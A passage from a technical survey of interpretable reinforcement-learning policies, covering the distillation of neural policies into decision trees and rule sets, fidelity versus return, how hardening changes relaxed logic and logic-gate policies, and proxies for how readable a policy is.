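Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which fidelity ranks two students in the wrong order. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The expert walks left and, just before the end, steps down to collect the largest reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the square where the expert steps down, but it gets no reward. Another student always goes right and disagrees with the expert at almost every step, but it reaches a reward at the right end that is nearly as large as the expert's.

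Something similar happens in practice. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled several neural policies into decision trees and two kinds of regression. One task was LunarLander, a simulation in which the policy fires engines to set a spacecraft down gently. They recorded the states that each network visited and fitted the students to its actions, which is again behaviour cloning. With a DQN as the expert, the results were:

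| Student | Same action as the network | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree copied the network more often than logistic regression did, but earned less than half the network's return. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs and takes the most probable one, earned almost twice the network's return. Qian and colleagues count this network, a DQN, among their weaker agents, so a student had room to do better. With a stronger expert, trained by a method called PPO, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the expert's return and the tree kept 81.8%.

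Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who plans to deploy the student, but for someone who wants to learn about the network, a return of 198.4% is as much of a warning as one of 45.6%. The first student lands far better than the network and the second far worse, so neither accurately shows how the network flies.

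High fidelity can also be trivial. On two Atari games, one of the networks took the same action at every step, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly. The printed trees also need careful reading, because they stop at a depth of three for readability, while the reported scores are for the full trees.

Equal success doesn't guarantee equal behaviour either. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pole on a cart and kept it nearly upright. The distilled tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps, but it switched rapidly between a few fixed levels of force, and the pole swung about 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to either side. This difference wouldn't show up in a count of successes, but it would be obvious to an engineer choosing a motor.

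Some disagreements between a tree and its network matter less than the fidelity score suggests. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a 100-leaf tree that matched a grid-control network in 78.3% of test states, almost the same fidelity as the LunarLander tree. When any of the top three actions counted as a match, agreement rose to 99.9%. The tree may mostly have differed from the network where actions were nearly tied, but only running it on the grid would show whether its alternative choices were safe.

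### Auditing the student and deploying the network

McCarthy and colleagues kept the network and used the rules to explain it. They reason that readable policies tend to perform worse, and that performance should arguably come first where safety matters. Other results give this argument some support. Kohler and colleagues found that students almost always matched their experts on simple control tasks but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree controlling a simulated robot called HalfCheetah scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that an extracted policy performs poorly when the tree approximates the expert poorly.

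When an auditor inspects an extracted tree in place of the network, every finding is about the tree, and the network may not share its faults. Bastani and colleagues found a losing position for one of their Pong trees that was harmless for the original network, but said they could not tell whether the network had losing positions of its own.

Finding no problems in the tree rules out problems in the network only if someone has bounded the effect of disagreements between the two. Several researchers have tried to do this. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained small teams of simulated drones to capture targets on a 20-by-20 grid, then distilled each drone's network into a tree with 97.9% fidelity. They used software to calculate that a team of five drones controlled by the trees would have a collision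 in 0.3% of episodes, under their limit of 1%.

To carry this result over to the networks, they prove a simple bound. If the student disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, the chance of any disagreement in an episode of H steps is at most Hε, so

P(network collides) ≤ P(tree collides) + Hε.

With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal point out that this bound is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. Meeting their 1% limit would require ε to be at most 0.007/200, which means a fidelity of at least 99.9965%.

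They therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. Rates for the other safety properties they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares, which helps explain why the collision rates were so close. The trees were less accurate about performance. They predicted that the team would capture all its targets in 43.8% of episodes, but with the networks it did so in 48.2%.

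This is useful evidence that the networks are safe, but it comes from the simulation, which would have been just as convincing without the trees. It also applies only to drones that start at random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could give different results. The trees, with about 1,800 decision nodes each, are not easy to read, and the paper recommends that auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions. A smaller tree would have been less faithful, since fidelity fell to 91.2% with a maximum depth of 10 instead of 15.

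Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, obtains a much tighter result for a small problem. The student is an ordered list of rules written in the logic programming language Prolog. The starting point is again a worst-case bound, this time on the return that the student loses:

loss ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest reward in one step, ε is the rate at which the student disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound already reaches 200 when the student disagrees in 1% of those states.

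The improvement comes from measuring how much each disagreement affects the return. For every state in which the two policies differ, Garrido-Merchán multiplies how often the expert visits it by how much the student would gain there from taking the expert's action once. The sum of these products, divided by 1 − γ, is the exact difference in return between the two policies. On a task with a key, a locked door and 16,944 reachable states, the certificate was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the worst-case bound, and it was informative in all fifteen training runs.

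The calculation requires a complete model of the environment and a list of every reachable state. An auditor who has those can check the network's action in each state directly, without a surrogate. The certificate also covers only return. Two policies can earn the same return even if only one of them behaves in the way that worries the auditor, and disagreements in states that the expert never visits do not affect the certificate.

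### Deploying the student

The alternative is to deploy the student in place of the network. Anything the auditor reads or proves about the student then applies to the policy making the decisions, and fidelity to the network matters only as a hint about how well the student will perform. Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes supports this approach, provided that the student is good enough.

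Extracted rules sometimes outperform the network they came from. The LunarLander tree in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* scored 233, compared with 149 for the network. Garrido-Merchán had a program edit the extracted rules, keeping a change only if an exact calculation showed that it raised the return. The edited rules reached the best possible return in every run, and they outperformed the network in all fifteen runs where its training had stopped early.

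A student that performs well in tests can still have faults that its teacher lacked, as the Pong tree did, so the engineer has to test the student itself rather than rely on the network's track record. The auditor also gains less from a student that is too large to read. Bastani and colleagues extracted a HalfCheetah tree that kept 96% of its network's return (4,014 of 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes. The tree that lost 44% on the same robot came from a project that capped tree size at 1,024. The two trees had different teachers, so the comparison is rough, but neither tree both performs well and is small enough for a person to read through.

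Garrido-Merchán proves that the conflict between keeping rules faithful to the network and keeping them few is partly unavoidable. The proof assumes that rules can only compare each input with one of B thresholds, and that the network's decision depends on a combination of inputs, such as position plus speed. As B increases, the disagreement between the rules and the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but for d inputs the number of rules grows at least as fast as B^(d−1). With the four inputs of the pole-balancing task, halving the disagreement multiplies the number of rules by about eight. On that task, the rule list earned less reward than trees from CART and VIPER in all fifteen runs.

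Better predicates can avoid the explosion. On another key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules from a network trained on an 8-by-8 grid. The rules also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, where trees that used the agent's coordinates earned no reward. The rules are short because one predicate gives the next move on the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal, which a search algorithm computes at every step. An auditor has to check that algorithm as well as the nine rules. Farooq and Iqbal also relied on hand-made features; with the drones' raw observations, their trees reached only 78.2% fidelity.

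Distillation can also serve purely as a training aid. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) trained logic-gate networks to match both the correct answers and a neural network's probabilities for every possible answer, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. They then discarded the neural network. Across 20 tabular datasets the benefit varied, with accuracy gains of up to 15%, and some logic-gate networks outperformed the neural networks they were trained to match. These were classifiers that make one prediction at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method also helps a policy whose actions affect the situations it faces later.

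## Training a policy as logic from the start

An engineer can train a logical policy directly on reward, so there is no neural expert that it might fail to match. But many methods train a continuous approximation of the logic and convert it to discrete logic at the end. This conversion can change what the policy does, so the auditor may read a policy that behaves differently from the one that was trained.

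### Relaxation and hardening

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves it. Logical rules provide almost no information about which direction that is. Under the rule "brake if speed is at least φ", for example, moving φ from 3.00 to 3.01 changes the action only if the speed lies between those values, so the slope is exactly zero for nearly every recorded state. A choice between AND and OR can't be adjusted in small steps at all, because it isn't a number.

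Trying every possible policy works only when the policies are small. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) considers a logic-gate network for recognising handwritten digits, with six layers of 64,000 gates. Each gate can be any of 16 kinds, so there are about 10^462,382 possible networks.

The common remedy has two steps. *Relaxation* replaces each yes-or-no value with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly, so that gradient descent can work. A threshold test becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

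σ(α(x − φ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − φ)))

Here α sets how steep the curve is. With a threshold of 3, a speed of 3.4 gives 0.60 if α is 1 and 0.98 if α is 10. After training, *hardening* turns these numbers back into yes-or-no values.

The relaxed policy and the hardened policy are different functions. They agree closely if training leaves nearly every value close to 0 or 1. But a policy may have learned to rely on intermediate values such as 0.6, which hardening changes to 1. An auditor should therefore ask which policy produced the returns in the developer's report.

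*Straight-through* training avoids most of this problem. The policy uses hard values whenever it acts, and the training algorithm treats them as soft only when it computes the gradient. This makes the gradient an approximation, but the auditor reads the same logic that the policy used to collect its reward.

### Differentiable decision trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the questions in a decision tree. Each node computes

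μ(x) = σ(α(β·x − φ)),

where β·x is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The tree doesn't choose one branch. It blends the two, so a tree with a single question gives action a the probability

π(a | x) = μ(x) · p_yes(a) + (1 − μ(x)) · p_no(a),

where p_yes and p_no are the action probabilities stored at the two leaves. In a deeper tree every leaf contributes, weighted by the product of the shares along its path. Nobody can read such a tree as a series of questions, because each node mixes all the inputs and every state follows all the paths at once.

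Silva and colleagues harden the tree by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node, rescaling the threshold to match, and replacing the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test. Each leaf then returns its most probable action.

Dropping inputs can do more damage than sharpening the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a node in a landing policy tests whether 0.9 × speed + 0.8 × tilt exceeds 1. At a speed of 0.7 and a tilt of 0.9, the sum is 1.35, so the output is mostly yes. The hardened node tests only whether speed exceeds 1.11, so its output is no. The new test is easier to read, but it leaves out the spacecraft's tilt.

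Silva and colleagues measured average rewards on four tasks, before and after hardening. They also tested decision lists trained the same way. Higher rewards are better in every row, including those with negative scores.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Soft list | Hardened list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 | 87.7 |
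| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −86.7 |
| Small StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |

The hardened tree still balances the pole and tracks fires better than the network does. On LunarLander, the soft policy is slightly better than the network, but the hardened one is much worse. In the StarCraft battle, the list loses almost all of its score when hardened. The paper's claim that its policies equal or outperform a neural network on every task is true of the soft trees, which people can't read, but the participants in its user study read hardened policies.

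Comparing average rewards is the quickest check on hardening, but it doesn't show where the behaviour changed. To find where, an engineer can run the hardened tree, look up the soft tree's action in every state it visits, and list the disagreements. The engineer can then trace each disagreement to a node that dropped an input it needed.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* introduced SYMPOL, which uses straight-through training instead. Even during training, every node rounds its sigmoid to 0 or 1 and uses exactly one input. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) stresses that the model therefore corresponds to an ordinary decision tree throughout training.

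To measure how much reward is lost in conversion, the SYMPOL paper compared each model's reward during training with that of the final tree. The difference, in standard deviations, was about 3.1 for hardened soft trees, 2.5 to 3.4 for trees distilled from a network, and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's trees were small, with about 50 nodes on average, and the paper describes a fault found by reading one.

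Removing the conversion loss doesn't make a small tree as capable as a network. On LunarLander, SYMPOL scored −57, against −221 for the hardened soft tree and 241 for a neural network. It did better where the inputs are categories, such as lava or wall. On one grid with a gap in a wall of lava, it scored 0.953, against 0.760 for the network. Training a tree is also less stable than training a network, because changing the question at the top of the tree can send every state down a different path. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on.

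Hirota and colleagues (October 2026) also use straight-through training for their trees, but each leaf holds a small linear controller, which computes the action as a weighted sum of all the inputs. Their trees output a plan of ten actions instead of a single one. In one version, the policy carries out the first action and shows the user the other nine as a forecast. It decides again at the next step, so its later actions can differ from the forecast.

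The plans make the trees much bigger. For LunarLander, a distilled tree with a single question has 38 parameters, two for the question and 18 for each of its two leaves. With ten-step plans, it has 362 because each leaf holds 180 numbers. A reader can easily tell which leaf applies, but then has to do arithmetic to learn what the spacecraft will do.

Hirota and colleagues got their best results by combining distillation with direct training. On a version of LunarLander with wind and random disturbances, a tree distilled from a network scored 125. Another tree started with the same questions and leaf controllers but kept learning from reward, and it scored 259, close to a small network's 272. With forecasts added, the tree scored 246 and had about 573 parameters, while a small network that also made forecasts had 756 parameters.

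The forecasts can warn of crashes if the engineer has a model of how the spacecraft moves. In 96 test runs, they predicted 15 of the 17 crashes, typically about seven steps ahead, but also predicted a crash in 29 of the 79 runs that ended safely.

### Rule sets as layers of a network

Neural DNF-MT, the method of Baugh and colleagues, trains a rule set as a small neural network. It has a layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs, with one OR for each action. Inputs run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node computes

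y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|).

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and a positive y counts as true. The setting δ makes the node an AND if it is 1 and an OR if it is −1. Suppose two inputs each have a weight of 6. With δ = 1, β is −6, so the total inside the tanh is 6 if both inputs are true, −6 if one is, and −18 if neither is. Only the first total is positive, as an AND requires. With δ = −1, β is 6 and the totals are 18, 6 and −6, so the total is positive unless both inputs are false, as an OR requires. A negative weight applies NOT to its input, and a weight of zero removes the input from the rule.

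Training begins with a weak logical bias, with δ at 0.1 or −0.1, because the network may otherwise fail to learn any rules. Extra penalties push the weights of the OR layer towards 0, 6 or −6. The action probabilities come from a *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

After training, software removes every connection that the policy can do without. It then sets large enough positive weights to 6, large enough negative weights to −6 and the rest to 0, and replaces tanh with a step function. The result translates directly into a logic program. For a corridor in which one square reverses the agent's moves, the whole program is "go left in state 1, otherwise go right". Baugh and colleagues prove that the rounded network and the program always agree, at least when no encoder generates the predicates. The translation also works in reverse, so people can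 edit the rules and load them back into the network.

Some tasks call for a random choice. If the corridor agent sees only the walls beside it, it can't tell the reversed square from its neighbour. For such tasks, the software leaves the OR layer soft and writes a program with probabilities. When there is no wall on either side, one such program moves the agent left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419.

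The rounding step can change behaviour. Baugh and colleagues give an example from their corridor with doors, in which one action depends on an OR of three conditions. The table shows what happens in a single state, where only "not a_2" is true.

| Condition | Trained weight | Value before rounding | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_13 | 1.29 | −0.51 | −0.7 | −6 |
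| not a_2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 6 |
| not a_9 | 4.33 | −0.78 | −3.4 | −6 |
| β | | | 2.1 | 12 |
| Total | | | −1.3 (false) | 6 (true) |

The trained network gave "not a_2" too little weight to trigger the action alone. In the rounded rule set, any one condition is enough, so the action fires. Another action is also true in this state, so the program now recommends two actions.

A program can also go wrong without contradicting itself. In a simplified game of Blackjack, the trained policies chose a different action from a reference strategy in 20.7% of states, and the extracted programs did so in 27.9%. The win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi task with 300 possible starting states, the rounded policies failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of them, or about 1%, which is few enough that an average score could easily hide the failures.

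When the observations are few enough to list, software can check the rounding on all of them. It runs the policy on each observation before and after rounding, and reports any where the action changed or the number of true actions isn't exactly one. Baugh and colleagues required extracted programs for the door corridor to give exactly one action at each step and to finish the task. Of 32 training runs, six never learned to finish in time, one failed at rounding, and 25 produced programs that solved the task in the fewest possible steps.

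### Logic-gate networks

Training chooses the logical operations in the logic-gate networks of Petersen and colleagues, whereas in a decision tree or rule set it chooses the tests and the designer fixes how they combine. Each neuron in these networks receives two inputs from the previous layer through fixed random wiring, and training selects one of the 16 possible two-input gates for it.

Both parts of the problem need relaxing. The signals become numbers between 0 and 1, which the gates treat as probabilities of independent events:

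| Gate | Relaxed form |
|---|---|
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b (exactly one) | a + b − 2ab |
| NOT a | 1 − a |

If a and b are exactly 0 or 1, these formulas give the same answers as the real gates. The choice of gate becomes a weighted average over all 16, with a softmax turning 16 learned scores w into weights:

output = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b), where pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ)

and fᵢ is the relaxed form of gate i. Hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight and feeds it real bits.

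Suppose a neuron puts 55% of its weight on AND and 45% on OR. For inputs of 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the neuron outputs 0.45 in training and 0 after hardening, which keeps only AND. One such neuron has little effect, but a logic-gate network chooses an action by adding up many outputs. If the total for braking comes from ten such neurons, it falls from 4.5 to 0, and the network instead chooses an action with a total of 3.

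Errors can also come from the arithmetic. The relaxed AND gate multiplies its inputs as if they were independent. If both inputs carry the same signal at 0.5, the gate outputs 0.25, although "a and a" should equal a. This error disappears only when the signals become exactly 0 or 1.

Later versions use hardening to fix more of the network. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (Yue and Jha, 2025) describes networks that also learn their thresholds and wiring. During training, each input to a gate is a weighted blend of all the signals in the previous layer, and hardening keeps only the signal with the largest weight. To concentrate the weight on one signal before hardening, Yue and Jha divide the scores that determine the weights by a "temperature" that falls as training goes on. With two options that score 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 splits the weight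 73 to 27, and a temperature of 0.1 puts over 99.99% on the first. They found that lowering the temperature gradually was decisive for accuracy and stable training.

Estimates of how much accuracy is lost in hardening vary. Petersen and colleagues report a gap of less than 0.1% on handwritten digits, and *LILogic Net* (2025) reports less than 0.1 percentage points by the end of training. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) found a larger gap early in training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but a very small one later. On the same photographs, Yousefi and colleagues report that hardening can reduce accuracy by 3%, and that the gap was larger and slower to close in deeper networks. They reduced the gap by 98% by adding random noise to the gate scores and using one hard gate per neuron whenever the network computes an output, with soft gates only for the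 gradient.

However, firm gate choices don't guarantee a good circuit. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that a relaxed network can be optimal, with every gate arbitrarily close to certain, and still harden into a circuit that is worse than the best available one by a fixed amount, because many tiny changes can add up. In experiments on CIFAR-10, how undecided a gate was turned out to be a poor predictor of how much the network's error changed when Gerlach hardened that gate. Showing an auditor that 99% of gates have converged therefore doesn't show that hardening was harmless.

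Even when accuracy is the same before and after hardening, individual answers can change, because hardening may correct some and spoil as many others. These figures also come from image classifiers. For a policy, the engineer should compare actions state by state before and after hardening, then measure the hardened circuit's return separately. Anything an auditor proves with a SAT solver should also be about the hardened circuit, since that is what will run.

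### A robot controller made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert presented their Differentiable Weightless Controllers at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and tested them on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They mainly wanted to save time and energy. On a small programmable chip, the finished circuits need only two or three clock cycles and about two billionths of a joule per action.

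At each step, a controller turns sensor readings into motor commands as follows:

1. It rescales each reading by its usual average and spread, and compares the result with 63 thresholds.
2. A layer of 1,024 lookup tables processes the resulting bits. Each table reads six of them and outputs one bit.
3. A second layer of about 1,024 tables does the same with the output of the first.
4. The tables in the second layer form one group for each motor. The circuit counts the ones in each group and converts the count into a command.

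If n of the N tables in a motor's group output a one, the motor's command is tanh(α(n/N − ½) + β), where training sets α and β for each motor. HalfCheetah has six motors with 171 tables each, so each motor's command can take 172 different values.

Training sets the table entries and the wiring. The tables are hard from the start, so there is no later hardening step that could change the behaviour. The algorithm estimates gradients from how a table's output would differ at its other entries. The robot still behaves differently after training in one respect, because it adds random variation to its actions only while it learns. Training also uses ordinary neural networks to estimate how good the actions are, but the finished controller doesn't need them.

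Kresse and Lampert used an algorithm called SAC to train ten controllers for each robot. The table lists their median returns alongside those of ordinary floating-point networks and networks that use only two- or three-bit numbers.

| Robot | Floating-point network | Low-precision network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
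| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The lookup tables match the floating-point networks on four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah, they learn to run, but not as fast. Kresse and Lampert suspected that the circuit was too small for this robot, so they built one with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input. Its median return was above 10,300, about the same as the low-precision network's. They had to leave the wiring between its layers random, because learning it would have required 1.6 billion parameters.

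Whether the tables match the network also depends on the training algorithm. Results were mixed with two others, DDPG and PPO. Under PPO, for example, the tables scored 1,600 on Ant compared with the network's 700, but 1,300 on Walker2d compared with the network's 2,400.

#### What its makers could read from it

Kresse and Lampert counted how many wires lead from each input's thresholds into the first layer, and found that Humanoid controllers use only about 275 of their 376 inputs. The torso's velocity had the most wires, which makes sense because the reward depends heavily on how fast the robot moves forward. The counts were similar across the ten controllers, which suggests they reflect the task more than chance.

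Kresse and Lampert also counted connections by threshold. Most connections led to thresholds close to an input's average value, with peaks just below and just above it. On some robots, more connections than expected led to extreme thresholds. Smaller circuits had fewer of these connections, so the researchers suspect many of the extra ones contribute little.

This limits what an auditor can conclude from the counts. An input with many wires may still have little effect, because a table can ignore any of its inputs. The counts also don't show the direction of an effect. They can show that a controller uses the robot's torso velocity, but not whether the robot speeds up or slows down when that velocity rises. Since 275 is an average over ten controllers, an auditor also needs the list of connected inputs for the controller that will run.

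#### How much there is to read

The two layers contain about 2,048 tables with 64 entries each, or about 131,000 bits, and have 12,288 input connections. For Humanoid, each connection into the first layer comes from one of 23,688 threshold bits, so recording it takes 15 bits. Each connection into the second layer comes from one of 1,024 tables, so recording it takes 10. The wiring therefore takes about 154,000 bits, more than the tables. A full description of the controller also includes the thresholds and two constants for each motor.

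Following a single decision by hand is hardly easier. One bit in the second layer depends on six tables in the first, each reading six thresholds, so it can depend on 36 predicates. Its truth table would have 2³⁶ rows, or about 69 billion. On HalfCheetah, that bit is one of 171 votes on the command to one motor. Although the controller is Boolean throughout, a person can't simulate a single decision or the whole policy.

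The Boolean form still helps an auditor in some ways that a floating-point network doesn't. The thresholds show where the behaviour can change. At most 6,144 of Humanoid's 23,688 threshold bits can be connected to the circuit, so at least 74% of them are unused and the auditor can ignore them. The circuit is also a finite logical object, which makes it suitable for analysis with SAT solvers.

Other results in the same paper suggest that a more readable policy would perform almost as well. Circuits a quarter as wide scored 5,700 instead of 6,100 on Humanoid, and 3,300 instead of 3,100 on Hopper. In a separate test, Kresse and Lampert reduced the number of inputs per table from six to two, and performance clearly dropped only on HalfCheetah. With two-input tables, each bit in the second layer depends on at most four predicates, so its truth table has at most 16 rows. The policy then becomes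 a vote among about a thousand small rules. A person could check each rule, but would have to add up hundreds of votes to get one motor command. Kresse and Lampert recommend choosing the number of inputs to suit the hardware, but two would be the better choice for auditing.

### The largest tasks so far

Researchers trained the trees and rule sets on tasks far smaller than Humanoid, which has 376 inputs. In the StarCraft battle that Silva and colleagues used, each unit received 37 numbers as input and had ten possible actions, and the battle came from a simplified version of the game. Neural DNF-MT couldn't learn the taxi task from reward, so Baugh and colleagues distilled that policy from a neural network. Kresse and Lampert write that it is unclear whether directly trained trees scale to continuous control with many inputs.

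Logic-gate networks have been developed further for classification than for control. Yue and Jha cite an accuracy of 86.29% for a convolutional version on CIFAR-10, and *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) examines how far such classifiers scale, up to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Suh and Jha list extensions to time series and to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The resources needed for training are a common obstacle. According to Kresse and Lampert, current methods need at least four floating-point parameters during training for every two-input gate in the finished circuit.

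Logical policies from 2025 and 2026 work with much simpler inputs than language-model agents, which read text and act by writing text or calling software tools. Neural DNF-MT reads state numbers, playing cards or a small grid, while the trees of Hirota and colleagues and the circuits of Kresse and Lampert read fixed lists of measurements. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), which Kresse and Lampert class as language modelling, is the closest work to language, but it predicts text and doesn't act in an environment. A logical policy for a language-model agent would need predicates about text, such as "the user has approved the payment", and probably a neural network to decide whether each one is true. An auditor could read the rules but would still have to trust the network that supplies their inputs.

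## Estimating readability without human readers

Recruiting people to read a policy takes time and money, so an auditor may first want to estimate whether readers could understand it at all. Many researchers use only a proxy, such as the number of rules. Each proxy misses some of what makes logic hard to read, and few have been shown to match how well people can understand a policy.

### Length, depth and exclusive-or

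The simplest proxies count parts, and they give different results even for a small policy. The lava policy, TURN if L ∨ (W ∧ E), has two rules as a rule set. As a tree, it has three questions and four leaves. The tree's longest path has three questions, and the average path over the six possible states has two. The totals approximate the effort of understanding the whole policy, while the path lengths approximate the effort of finding one action.

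Reporting only one of these can mislead. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) define an interpretable policy as a decision tree and measure its complexity by depth alone. They prove that a flat maze with k obstacles always has an optimal tree whose depth grows only with log k. For 100 obstacles, the first stage of their construction takes about 16 questions to locate the agent, which a patient person could follow. But the edges of the obstacles can divide the maze into about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs a branch for each, which is too many for anyone to read through in search of a fault.

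Counting parts also ignores how the parts combine. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested how well people learn different kinds of logical rule. The 215 participants saw pictures of imaginary amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the size and shape of their nuclei. They studied which amoebas belonged to a species for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every possible amoeba from memory. Together, the species covered 41 logically distinct types of rule.

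Feldman compared people's accuracy with each rule's *Boolean complexity*, the number of *literals* (mentions of a predicate or its negation) in the shortest equivalent formula. The table gives examples, with A, B and C standing for any predicates.

| Rule | Shortest formula | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Lava ahead | L | 1 |
| Both of two | A ∧ B | 2 |
| At least one of two | A ∨ B | 2 |
| The lava policy's rule for TURN | L ∨ (W ∧ E) | 3 |
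| Exactly one of two (exclusive-or) | (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) | 4 |
| An even number of three | (A ∧ ((B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C))) ∨ (¬A ∧ ((B ∧ C) ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C))) | 10 |

People made more mistakes when the shortest formula was longer. They did better when the species contained fewer than half of the amoebas. Together, these two effects explained about half of the variation in performance. The second effect may explain an older finding that people learn AND more easily than OR, although both have two literals. A ∧ B is true for one of the four combinations of A and B, while A ∨ B is true for three.

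The lava policy has the same logical form as one of Feldman's easier rules. TURN covers five of the eight combinations of L, W and E, and FORWARD covers three, so people should find the rule for moving forward slightly easier to learn than the rule for turning.

Exclusive-or matters most for logic-gate networks, where it takes a single gate, just like AND. But the equivalent formula using AND, OR and NOT has twice as many literals as an AND, and it grows quickly when one exclusive-or feeds into another. One circuit can therefore be much harder to read than another with the same number of gates, and an auditor should count the gates of each kind as well as the total.

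Feldman's participants learned rules from examples, whereas an auditor has the rule and must work out what it implies. In a commentary published with the experiment, *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) asked how far the result would extend beyond this restricted kind of concept. The experiment also doesn't show how much harder negation makes a written rule to read. Boolean complexity counts ¬L the same as L, and the pictures contained no negations, since a large nucleus is as easy to see as a small one. A reader may find "not (wall ahead and not left empty)" harder than its count of two literals suggests. No known fast method always finds the shortest formula, so for large policies an auditor has to settle for an approximation.

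### Predicates without meaning

The counts above don't measure how easy each predicate is to understand. The predicates "lava ahead" and "feature 13 at most 0.81", where feature 13 is a number that a neural network computes from a camera image, each add one literal to a formula and one question to a tree. But a reader who knows the lava grid understands the first immediately and cannot interpret the second.

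An auditor could try to give feature 13 a meaning by collecting images on either side of 0.81 and looking for what each group has in common. Suppose most of the images at or below the threshold show lava ahead. Renaming the test "lava ahead" would make the rules much easier to read, but if the name and the test disagree in 3% of images, a reader will mispredict the policy in some of them. Those may well be the unusual cases the auditor is looking for.

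A test on a measured quantity, such as "speed at most 0.04", falls between the two. The reader knows what the test refers to but may not know why the threshold is 0.04 and not 0.05.

An auditor can start by listing every distinct predicate in the policy and checking whether someone who knows the task could tell if each one is true from a description of the situation, without running any software. If they couldn't for many of the predicates, the length of the rules hardly affects how readable the policy is.

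### Unnecessary tests in decision trees

The usual explanation for a tree's action is the path that led to it. In the lava policy's tree, one path to TURN tests all three conditions: no lava ahead, a wall ahead, and the left square empty. The last two (W ∧ E) are enough, because the agent would still turn if there were lava. The lava test is on the path only because the tree runs it first, so the path wrongly suggests that the agent turns partly because there is no lava.

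Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. To find out whether a test on a path is needed, their method removes it and looks at every path that leads to a different action. If each of those paths still contradicts one of the remaining tests, the removed test was unnecessary. The lava tree has two paths to FORWARD:

- no lava, no wall
- no lava, a wall, left square not empty

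The "no lava" test can be removed from the path to TURN because "wall ahead" still contradicts the first of the other paths and "left square empty" still contradicts the second. If "wall ahead" were removed instead, nothing would contradict the first path, so that test has to stay.

That path has only one unnecessary test, but a path can have many. Suppose an agent turns if x₁ and x₂ are true, or x₃ and x₄, and so on up to x₉ and x₁₀. The rule set for this policy has five rules with two predicates each. The corresponding tree has a path with ten tests that ends in TURN because x₉ and x₁₀ are true, so the other eight tests are irrelevant to that decision. Every test in the tree is needed for some state, so the unnecessary tests on this path come from the tree format, and a rule set avoids them.

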